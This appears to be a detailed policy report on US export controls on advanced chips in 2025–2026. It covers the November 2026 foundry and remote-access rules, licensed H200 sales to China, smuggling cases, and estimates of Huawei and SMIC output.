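These designers now generally have to be approved or authorized. A Singaporean company can apply for approval unless it is Chinese-owned, in which case TSMC needs a license for every chip it makes for the company at 16 nanometers or below. Location and ownership count separately, so the change affects both a Chinese-owned design firm in Munich and a German company's design subsidiary in Shanghai.

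BIS also began requiring foundries to get a license for any chip that falls under 3A090.a if its designer is neither approved nor authorized, wherever the chip is going.

The rule took effect three days after BIS released it. Morrison Foerster notes a 30-day grace period for some shipments already on their way, but the grace period did not cover wafers still inside a fab.

### How TSMC and Samsung responded

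TSMC told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer gets a US license, according to two people quoted in *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, a Reuters report of November 20 in The Straits Times. Chinese designers can generally still use its 28- and 40-nanometer processes if their chips need neither HBM nor advanced packaging. Those processes use planar transistors, so the presumption does not cover them. TSMC probably added the HBM and packaging conditions as a precaution, because a package of many older dies would still be controlled if its TPP reached 4,800.

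TSMC is also looking more closely at where customers operate, who their parent companies and main shareholders are, who packages their chips and how the chips are shipped. The checks cover orders from subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia. Publicly, the company said only that it would comply with the new regulations.

Chinese AI companies apparently kept more access than the November 2024 letter suggested. Another person told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers could still use TSMC's 7-nanometer process until November 19. Reuters could not verify how the designers' orders worked. They may have been for chips below the limits, which TSMC could make once it or an approved packager had attested to the transistor count.

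The Financial Times reported that Samsung had also suspended some shipments to Chinese customers. Samsung's foundry and South Korean packagers had used the approved-packager route as a fast track for designers from third countries, but BIS has now sharply narrowed the route. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that the change is meant to stop Chinese companies from ordering advanced chips through shell companies in third countries, and that there is concern in South Korea that Samsung's foundry and the packagers will lose business.

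Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC also put several shipments to non-Chinese designers on hold while it reviewed their compliance. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) notes that TSMC has not confirmed this. Chinese customers provide only a small part of TSMC's revenue, some of it from older processes, so the company can bear the loss far more easily than they can.

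### Three designs under the old and new rules

A company in Shanghai might design a phone processor for TSMC's 4-nanometer process with 15 billion transistors, no high-bandwidth memory and a total processing performance of 400, a quarter of the lowest figure in 3A090.a. Under the January 2025 rule, TSMC would have to presume that the chip was a data-center processor, and the designer's datasheet could not overcome that presumption. If ASE packaged the chip in Taiwan and attested that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors, TSMC could ship it without a license.

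As of November 19, TSMC can no longer rely on ASE's count. It must treat the phone chip as an advanced AI processor and apply for a license. BIS normally applies a presumption of denial to shipments of such processors from Taiwan to China, although it could be more lenient with a chip that is obviously for phones. The designer cannot easily switch to a 28-nanometer process, because the chip would be several times larger and would drain the phone's battery.

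**A Chinese AI chip.** A large AI processor from the same company, with 60 billion transistors and a TPP of 6,000, needed a license before the change and still does. The rule affects smaller AI chips. A chip with 25 billion transistors and a TPP of 1,500 is below the limits of 3A090.a, and until November 18 TSMC could make it without a license based on an attested transistor count. The designer now needs a license, even though the control list itself does not restrict the chip.

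A dishonest designer could have used the same route for the half-size A100 described above. The chip would have passed on its transistor count, and the foundry would have needed some other way to learn that it was controlled. The new rule closes this gap, but only by treating the honest designer's 1,500-TPP chip the same as the dishonest designer's chip.

Suppose a start-up designs an AI chip for data centers that falls under 3A090.a. Its status depends on where it is located. An Indian start-up without Chinese owners can be an authorized designer if it accepts the reporting requirements, because India is in group A:5. The new designer-based requirement does not apply to it for now, though it may still need a license for some destinations. To keep this status in 2027, it will have to apply for approval and hope for an answer within 180 days.

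Israel is in neither A:1 nor A:5. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) specifically names Israeli designers as unable to qualify as authorized, and predicts immediate disruption for those that BIS has not already approved. Before the change, whether TSMC needed a license depended on where the chip was going. BIS had said it would not enforce the worldwide requirement it introduced in January 2025, so TSMC could generally supply such a designer for customers in friendly countries. Now TSMC needs a license wherever it ships the chip.

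The start-up could also have trouble with much simpler products. Israel is a close US partner, but it is also in group D:4. As the National Law Review describes the rule, an Israeli designer of a small camera chip for cars therefore could not use the transistor-count routes either.

### Is the rule too broad?

The main complaint is that a rule about AI processors is holding up chips for phones, televisions and cars. The 16- and 14-nanometer processes are about ten years old, and many everyday products contain chips made on them. A source told Nikkei Asia that the rule would delay shipments to designers around the world and hurt start-ups in many Asian countries.

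Some of the criticism targets the wrong rule. Foundries had worked with the presumption about 16- and 14-nanometer chips for nearly two years, although Tom's Hardware describes it as new. Tom's Hardware also reports that even a chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors and no HBM remains suspect, which may come from a drafting error. In the January 2025 version, the last paragraph of Note 1 applies the presumption to packages "below 30 billion" transistors, but BIS's explanation uses "exceeding". The rest of the note makes sense only with "exceeding".

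BIS has good reason to rely on node and transistor count, because a foundry can check both, with the packager's help, without trusting the customer. A test based on TPP would be fairer in principle, since the control list limits TPP itself, but the foundry would often have to take the figure from the customer it was checking. The Sophgo case shows how much can go wrong when a foundry relies on what its customer says. The original rule also placed only a modest burden on most of the industry, since BIS says that designers in Taiwan and the partner countries provide the vast majority of foundries' revenue.

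That argument supports the January 2025 rule better than the November 2026 change. ASE can count the transistors in a Chinese phone chip as accurately as in a Japanese one. For Chinese designers, BIS has replaced the test of the chip with a test of who owns the company. BIS could defend the change by citing chips that pass the count but exceed the limits, and Chinese companies' long record of ordering through intermediaries. The use of intermediaries justifies the ownership checks, but neither reason requires BIS to presume that a television chip is an AI processor.

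A lower transistor limit for these designers would have dealt with much of the problem. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of 15,824 and about 80 billion transistors. A chip with the same performance per transistor would reach 1,600, the lowest TPP in 3A090.a, with about 8 billion. BIS could have set the limit at 8 billion and let an approved packager clear most chips for televisions, home electronics and simpler car systems. The best phone processors exceed that limit and would still have needed a license or another exemption. BIS would also have had to lower the limit as designers got more performance from each transistor.

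BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027. In the meantime, it can approve ordinary phone and car chips through individual licenses, and the harm to their makers will depend largely on how quickly it does so. A designer that has to wait too long for a license may turn to a Chinese foundry, which needs no US license to sell to it.

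## Sales of finished AI chips to China, and access by remote computing

A Chinese company that cannot have its own processor made at TSMC can try to buy a finished one. US policy on such sales has changed direction several times since April 2025. The US government now licenses sales of some chips that it used to refuse, on conditions meant to give US customers priority. Few of these chips have reached mainland China, partly because the Chinese government has held them back. Chinese companies have also used smuggled chips and rented time on chips in other countries.

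### The H20 in 2025

Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay just below the limits in 3A090, so at first it could sell the chip to China without a license. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed one, because the H20 might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025), officials later said that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future". The requirement also covered AMD's MI308.

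By July the administration was ready to let sales resume. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which studies competition with China's Communist Party, objected. It argued that a ban would not simply shift demand to Chinese chips, because no Chinese company could match the scale at which Nvidia could make H20s. It cited Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who had told Congress in June that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips that year.

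Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from AI chips sold in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* identifies two possible legal obstacles to such payments: the Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, and the law behind the export controls bars BIS from charging license fees.

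### The January 2026 license rule

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the government would collect 25 percent. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

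Two existing products fall within these limits. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, only 81 below the limit, and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, is far above the TPP limit.

The change applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. An application to send H200s to Alibaba in Hangzhou can get case-by-case review, but one to send them to an Alibaba data center in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial.

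To get the more lenient review, the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any existing or new US order for any of its advanced chips, or divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US users. This condition is hard to meet with newly made H200s, because they need the same 4-nanometer capacity as Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Two H200s take roughly the logic dies and memory of one B300. Nvidia can meet the condition more easily with chips already in stock.

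The ban on diversion covers only foundry capacity, although Epoch AI found that memory was the scarcer input. A memory shortage would break the conditions only if it delayed a US customer's order.

BIS also limits a company's exports of a chip to China and Macau to 50 percent of its shipments of that chip to US customers for use in the United States. The limit is expressed in units in BIS's explanation and in total TPP in the binding text, but for a single model the result is the same. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to US customers for use in the United States, it could send 500,000 to China. US shipments are counted from the chip's first commercial shipment in the United States, so an older chip can have a large allowance even when US buyers have moved on to newer ones. A chip made only for China, as the H20 was, would have no allowance.

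The conditions also bar military users and companies on the Entity List from receiving the chips or using them remotely. The exporter must describe the site's security and how the buyer screens its customers, and must list the intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places. If the buyer rents out computing power, it may not give undisclosed users the weights (the numbers that training produces) of a model trained on the chips unless BIS agrees.

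Finally, before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent US laboratory has to test a sample there to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application stated. BIS has no comparable check on what happens to the chips in China, and for that it depends heavily on information from the buyer.

### A tariff for two chips

The laboratory test forces a chip made in Taiwan to enter the United States, where it meets a 25 percent tariff. Trump imposed the tariff on January 14, 2026, under Section 232, as the first phase of a wider plan for semiconductor tariffs. It covers chips in two performance brackets, which Mondaq (2026) sets out:

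- a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 with a memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second
- a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 with a memory bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200 gigabytes per second

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Neither |
| H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 | Neither, because its memory is too slow |
| H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | First |
| MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Second |
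| B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | Neither |

The tariff's brackets exclude the Blackwell chips that US data centers most want. Even an H200 is exempt if it is for a large US data center, research, repairs, a start-up or several other domestic uses. The tariff therefore falls mainly on chips passing through the United States. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes it as a tariff on covered chips intended for customers outside the country.

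ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests that the import duty may let the government collect its 25 percent without breaking the ban on license fees. Because the payment is formally a duty on imports, it also looks less like the export tax that the Constitution forbids.

### What the United States approved and what arrived

License figures are normally confidential, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee published some on November 19, 2026. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, or about a quarter. The approved chips' combined computing power equals roughly 5 percent of the worldwide total, which the survey in the Taipei Times estimated to be equivalent to 17.1 million H100s.

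Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies account for 31 percent of the approved chips, and all are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former US official, questioned whether the department had done any serious security review. The department replied that the January rule added significant security requirements. Being on the Pentagon's list does not by itself rule out a license, because BIS uses its own definition of a military user.

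Deliveries of approved chips were slow to begin. A Commerce Department official told Congress on February 24 that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May, about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy, but Nvidia had delivered nothing. In July, Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few", according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent then received the first deliveries. Most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

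Both governments contributed to the delay. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said Beijing had not let companies buy the chips because it wanted them to invest in China's own industry. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Secretary says Nvidia still hasn't sold any H200 AI GPUs* (2026) also cites reports of a backlog at BIS, where Kessler was said to be reviewing every application himself.

China loosened its restrictions slightly in July, when officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train AI models, according to a report by The Information cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Beijing wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for inference, which means running trained models. By November, several large internet companies had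 received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending approval to enter the mainland.

Nvidia's accounts are hard to reconcile with a stockpile of that size. The company reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on October 25. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, whereas 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Perhaps Nvidia has not yet counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sold, or the stockpile figure, which comes from two unnamed people, is too high.

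On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

### Smuggled chips and the Megaspeed case

Chips also reach China without a license, usually through a buyer in another country. Nobody knows how many, but the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated 10,000 to several hundred thousand for 2024, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Amo, a Democratic congressman. According to the same letter, the Justice Department broke up a smuggling ring in 2025 that had exported at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 each, that is only about 5,000 chips.

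Prices in mainland China suggest that smuggling does not meet demand. CNA reports that sellers there were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s by the end of October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. US controls and Beijing's import limits both contribute to the shortage, so the price does not measure the effect of either alone.

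The most prominent diversion case involves Megaspeed, a data-center company based in Singapore. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 whether it was routing Nvidia chips to China. Its assets had grown about 90-fold in roughly a year, to almost $3 billion. Megaspeed says there is no evidence that it exported chips to China, and has hired a US law firm to count the chips it owns.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned on November 12, 2026, after news of his affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* reports that China denied trying to entrap him, and that Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that national security or company secrets were compromised. Nvidia's board then set up a committee on national security and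 export-control compliance. Kress announced the halt in H200 shipments five days after the resignation, but she did not link the two.

Investigators have not publicly established that Megaspeed diverted chips. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) found no public charges or court filings as of December 1 and noted that most of the account comes from unnamed officials. Trump has said the FBI is looking into the matter involving Huang, but neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has confirmed an investigation.

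### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company can also use Nvidia's chips by renting time in a data center abroad. The data reaches the company over the internet, and the chips never enter China. A BIS rule of October 2023 required a license to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not specify whether the requirement covered renting. National Law Review (2026) reports that as Chinese demand for the chips themselves then collapsed, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, partly because of data centers built to serve Chinese customers.

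The Biden administration tried to limit this kind of growth country by country. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided countries into three groups. According to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), 18 allies could import chips without limit, while countries under a US arms embargo faced a presumption of denial. Each remaining country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, which it could raise by making security commitments. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule, and BIS never enforced it.

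Few limits remained on renting remote access to chips. In June 2026, FDD (2026), a Washington institute that favors strict controls, criticized new Commerce Department guidance that let companies keep using controlled equipment they had bought without a license. The guidance also did not require chip producers to check whether their orders were going to Chinese subsidiaries in other countries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, in the same rule that tightened the checks on foundries. BIS also began requiring a license to send advanced chips to any data center outside the United States if the supplier knows that the center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. It reviews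 these applications case by case.

The requirement begins at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758), which fill 95 standard servers of eight. National Law Review calculates that 223 B300s are enough. The threshold is low, at less than half the 26.9 million TPP that the Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer buy each year without a license. With servers and cooling, 760 H100s draw roughly one megawatt, while in 2025 BIS had advised exporters to look closely at data centers above ten megawatts.

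Suppose a data center in Johor, Malaysia, rents 500 H100s to one Chinese company and 300 to another. The total is about 12.7 million TPP, so the center is over the limit although neither customer is. Moving one customer to a second site would not help if the two sites share work over a network, because BIS would count them together. The data center's suppliers would need a license to send it more chips. Its operator would also need one to keep serving both customers, because BIS treats a change to a restricted use as a transfer of the chips within the country. For arrangements that already existed, operators have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a license.

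Suppliers have to find out who the data center's customers are and who owns them. If the data center refuses to disclose this, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a violation. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the requirement also covers computing used to train models for restricted companies, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by hiring someone else to do the training.

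The license requirement has two gaps. It does not apply to systems that only recommend products or content, such as those that rank videos on a social network. The Bureau considers these harmless, but they use the same chips as other AI work, and an inspector might find it hard to tell what a chip is being used for. The rule also leaves out data centers in the United States, since chips there have not been exported, so its terms still allow a Chinese company to rent from a data center in Texas.

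A separate provision aimed at smuggling now requires suppliers to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the use. Buyers with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports, so a US cloud company can keep expanding in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for a license. The Bureau has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export rules.

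When BIS (2026) announced the rule, it noted, unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. The law firm WilmerHale sees this as a sign of disagreement within the government. It also doubts the rule's legal basis, partly because Congress has not passed the bill on remote access that BIS had supported.

BIS's reading of its 2023 rule may be just as contentious. The agency now holds that the rule already required a license when a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power, and that companies that had no license should report themselves. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements* (2026) says this may cast doubt on contracts in which Chinese customers rent whole servers. Many operators had believed such contracts were legal.

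### Whether to sell

David Sacks, as the White House adviser on AI, made the main case for selling. He argued that Huawei has less reason and less money to catch up if Chinese companies can buy good US chips, and that the United States will have "lost" if Huawei's chips are everywhere in five years. Nvidia's Huang argued similarly. Kessler said controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the US technology industry.

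White House officials also thought Huawei was already close to Nvidia. According to a report quoted by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), they judged that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, and they expected Huawei to make "a few million" Ascend 910C processors in 2026. If they were right, refusing to sell the H200 would deny China little. The committee replied that Huawei gets this performance by linking ever larger numbers of weaker chips. CloudMatrix uses 384 processors, more than five times as many as the NVL72's 72, and China is weakest in chip production.

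China's behavior is the best evidence on whether chip sales create dependence, and it mostly counts against Sacks's view that they do. Stewart Baker, a former US security official, called the idea "a delusion" in Free Malaysia Today's *Trump's green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025), because Beijing would push for its own chip industry whatever Washington sold. Within a year, Beijing was holding back the H200s its companies had ordered. By steering H200s toward training and Chinese chips toward inference, it can use US products where its own are weakest and still protect Huawei's market. Chinese companies are much keener on Nvidia. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that meets the export rules, worth more than $35 billion at list price.

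The revenue argument is weak while chips are scarce. Licensed Hopper chips sold to China made up only about 2 percent of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue in the quarter ending October 25. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new data-center rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). But Kress said the rule would not reduce Nvidia's revenue, because other customers were waiting for the same chips.

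Opponents' main argument is that the sales would give China the computing power it lacks for training AI. IANS's *Trump's chip export move to China sparks bipartisan outcry* (2025) reports that eight Democratic senators noted that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, had called its lack of advanced US chips its "single biggest impediment". Amo's letter cites an estimate that China will not have a chip to match the H200's processing power until 2028. FDD says the Chinese military has tried to buy advanced Nvidia chips, which makes the ban on military users both important and hard to enforce. The 879,000 approved chips would have been more than four times Huawei's estimated output of advanced chips in 2025, and the H200 is more powerful than Huawei's chips.

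The other objection is that chips for China use up scarce parts. In January 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) noted that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Nvidia would have had to make the rest with the same type of high-bandwidth memory that its Blackwell chips need. By the two-for-one ratio above, 1.3 million new H200s would use the parts needed for about 650,000 B300s. The objection is weaker for the sales the government approved, because existing stock could have covered most of them.

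Congress considered a provision in the annual defense bill that would have made chip companies serve US customers before selling abroad. It had support in both parties, but Nvidia opposed it and lawmakers took it out, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The January rule includes a similar condition, but it applies only to exports to China, and BIS can change it without a vote in Congress. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has sponsored a bill that would write performance limits for chip exports into law. He later published the license figures.

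## What the controls have done to China's chipmaking

A Chinese chip designer that has lost access to TSMC and cannot rely on importing Nvidia's chips needs a domestic fab, and for the most advanced logic chips that means SMIC, China's largest foundry. SMIC's best process packs transistors about as densely as one that TSMC introduced in 2020. According to the most detailed estimate, Huawei, SMIC's most important AI customer, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Controls on chipmaking machines and memory explain much of that gap, but it is harder to tell how much they have slowed Chinese AI.

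### Controls on machines

SMIC has never been able to buy an EUV machine. Under pressure from Washington, the Netherlands has barred ASML from selling them to China since 2019. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licenses for US equipment going to Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. In 2023 the Dutch government extended its restrictions to the best machines of the previous generation, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light.

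Chinese chipmakers responded by buying the DUV machines they could still get. Their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. The article cites an estimate that Chinese fabs now have at least 340 DUV machines. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). A ban on new sales would therefore take years to have its full effect, but a ban on servicing would work faster because yields would start to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance.

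The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would do both. It would give the Netherlands and Japan a deadline (150 days in the original version, eight months in the latest) to stop most DUV sales and servicing in China. If they refused, the United States would apply its foreign direct product rule to their machines. The Dutch government rejected the bill in November 2026. Support in Congress grew after the affair that led Jensen Huang to resign from Nvidia, which reinstated him 11 days later. Lawmakers may add it to the annual defense bill in December.

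The bill would also affect ordinary chips. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometer chips, which go into cars and home electronics. It could not expand that production without new DUV machines. ASML earned 19 percent of its revenue in China in the first nine months of 2026. Sales like these help pay for the research that keeps foreign toolmakers ahead of Chinese ones.

### Making 7-nanometer-class chips without EUV

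The finest pattern a single DUV exposure can print typically repeats about every 86 nanometers. The finest wires in N+3, SMIC's newest process, repeat every 32.5 nanometers. To make them, SMIC first prints lines about 130 nanometers apart. It coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, leaving two thin walls for each line. It then repeats the process on the walls, turning each printed line into four. Further masks cut the lines wherever the circuit needs a gap.

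Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, worked this out by cutting open a Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor, and measuring its layers under an electron microscope. They did the same with a chip made on N6, an improved version of TSMC's 7-nanometer process. SMIC's N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, slightly more than N6's roughly 108 million, but N6 doesn't need fourfold patterning. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for its Rubin processors, fits about 224 million.

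TechInsights found that N+3 is still much less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometer processes, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. Some observers had expected N+3 to be a 5-nanometer process.

The extra steps lower SMIC's yield. People in the industry put it at about 40 percent, compared with the usual 80 percent, so SMIC needs about twice as many wafers to make the same number of working chips. MForum.ru's *Китай нарастит производство передовых чипов в 5 раз за 2 года?* (2026) cites a rumored yield of only 30 percent for SMIC's 7-nanometer process.

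Low yields also affect what Huawei can design. Its main AI processor in 2025, the Ascend 910C, used two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, many of them made by TSMC. The Ascend 950, which relies much more on SMIC, uses two dies of about 400 square millimeters each. If randomly scattered defects ruined 60 percent of the smaller dies, defects at the same density would ruin about 78 percent of the larger ones.

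The chips also use more power. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20 percent more integer work than the Kirin 9030's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. Apple's better core design and TSMC's process both contribute to that difference.

David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, says Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their circuits any further with the machines they have. Ahmad and Wagner think they can, but at a rising cost. They estimate that SMIC's next process could use fourfold patterning on more layers to reach 138 million transistors per square millimeter, about the same density as the 5-nanometer process TSMC was already selling in 2020.

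### TSMC's fab in Nanjing

The machine controls also apply to foreign companies' fabs in China. TSMC has one in Nanjing that makes 16- and 28-nanometer chips, and the 16-nanometer lines are advanced enough to need licensed US equipment. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted the fab for a year. It later made the fab a "validated end-user", a standing authorization that let suppliers ship approved machines, spare parts and chemicals there without applying for a license each time.

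BIS withdrew the status at the end of 2025, as it did for the larger Chinese memory fabs of Samsung and SK Hynix. In January 2026 TSMC announced that it had received an annual license instead. Like the old status, the license spares suppliers from applying individually, so the Nanjing fab could keep running without interruption. But TSMC now needs Washington's approval every year. BIS said when it announced the change that it would license the operation of existing fabs but did not intend to let their owners add capacity or upgrade the technology. The Nanjing fab can therefore keep making its current chips, but TSMC's newer processes stay out of China.

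### How many AI processors China makes

Huawei does not publish its production figures, so outsiders estimate them from the supply of parts. Epoch AI estimated how much memory Huawei could get from each source in 2026 and how many Ascend processors that memory would support.

| Processor | Source of its memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
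| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Huawei's total is 1.5 million processors, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. On paper, Huawei's processors have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia's have the computing power of 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore 3.8 percent of Nvidia's in computing power, or 6 percent at the ends of Epoch AI's ranges most favorable to Huawei. If Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of China's domestic output, as Epoch AI assumes, the country's total is about 5 percent of Nvidia's. Nvidia is only one of TSMC's AI customers, so the gap between Chinese fabs and TSMC is even larger.

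These figures probably make Huawei look stronger than it is. Epoch AI's totals imply that a 910C has about 80 percent of an H100's computing power, but researchers at DeepSeek found that it performs only 60 percent as well, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The newer Ascend 950 can handle more compact number formats, but it has only about half the computing power of an H100, less than the 910C has. Huawei has lost access to TSMC's dies and is now making more processors with less computing power in each.

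The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei more than SMIC's output does. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimeters, enough for about 28 two-die processors at a 40 percent yield. At that rate, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in the table would need roughly 3,200 wafers a month. Estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity are all much higher. MForum.ru, relaying a Nikkei Asia report, gives 20,000 wafers a month for China's 7- and 5-nanometer processes in early 2026, with a target of 100,000 within one or two years. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast 60,000 for SMIC in 2026, which is still well below the lowest year-end estimate for TSMC's N2 alone.

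Other Chinese chip designers may still have trouble getting wafers. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes foundry capacity as their most immediate constraint. Huawei also uses SMIC's best lines to make its phone processors, which it needs by the tens of millions.

About 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million processors use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign stacks in the last months of 2024, just before US controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend mainly on CXMT, which is forecast to expand from about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would still produce only about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028.

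The amount of smuggled HBM is the least certain part of the estimate. Epoch AI inferred it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors, and calls the result speculative. But Huawei would remain far behind Nvidia with almost any amount of smuggling. Smuggling in ten times its domestic HBM supply would cost Huawei more than $40 billion in 2028 and raise its output to only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

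Official estimates have been much less consistent. BIS gave Congress a figure of 200,000 advanced chips for 2025, a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000. Foreign dies and memory probably account for much of the difference. The White House's forecast for 2026 appears to have been too high, at least for the 910C.

### China's work on EUV machines

China could remove SMIC's main handicap by building its own EUV machines. Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* relays a Reuters account of a prototype that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, completed in early 2025. The prototype filled almost an entire factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. The government wants it to make working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

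The optics are a major obstacle. All materials absorb EUV light, including glass, so the machine has to use mirrors. The German company Zeiss takes months to make and align the mirrors for ASML's machines. Chinese institutes have passed EUV light through an optical system of their own, but it is less accurate than Zeiss's.

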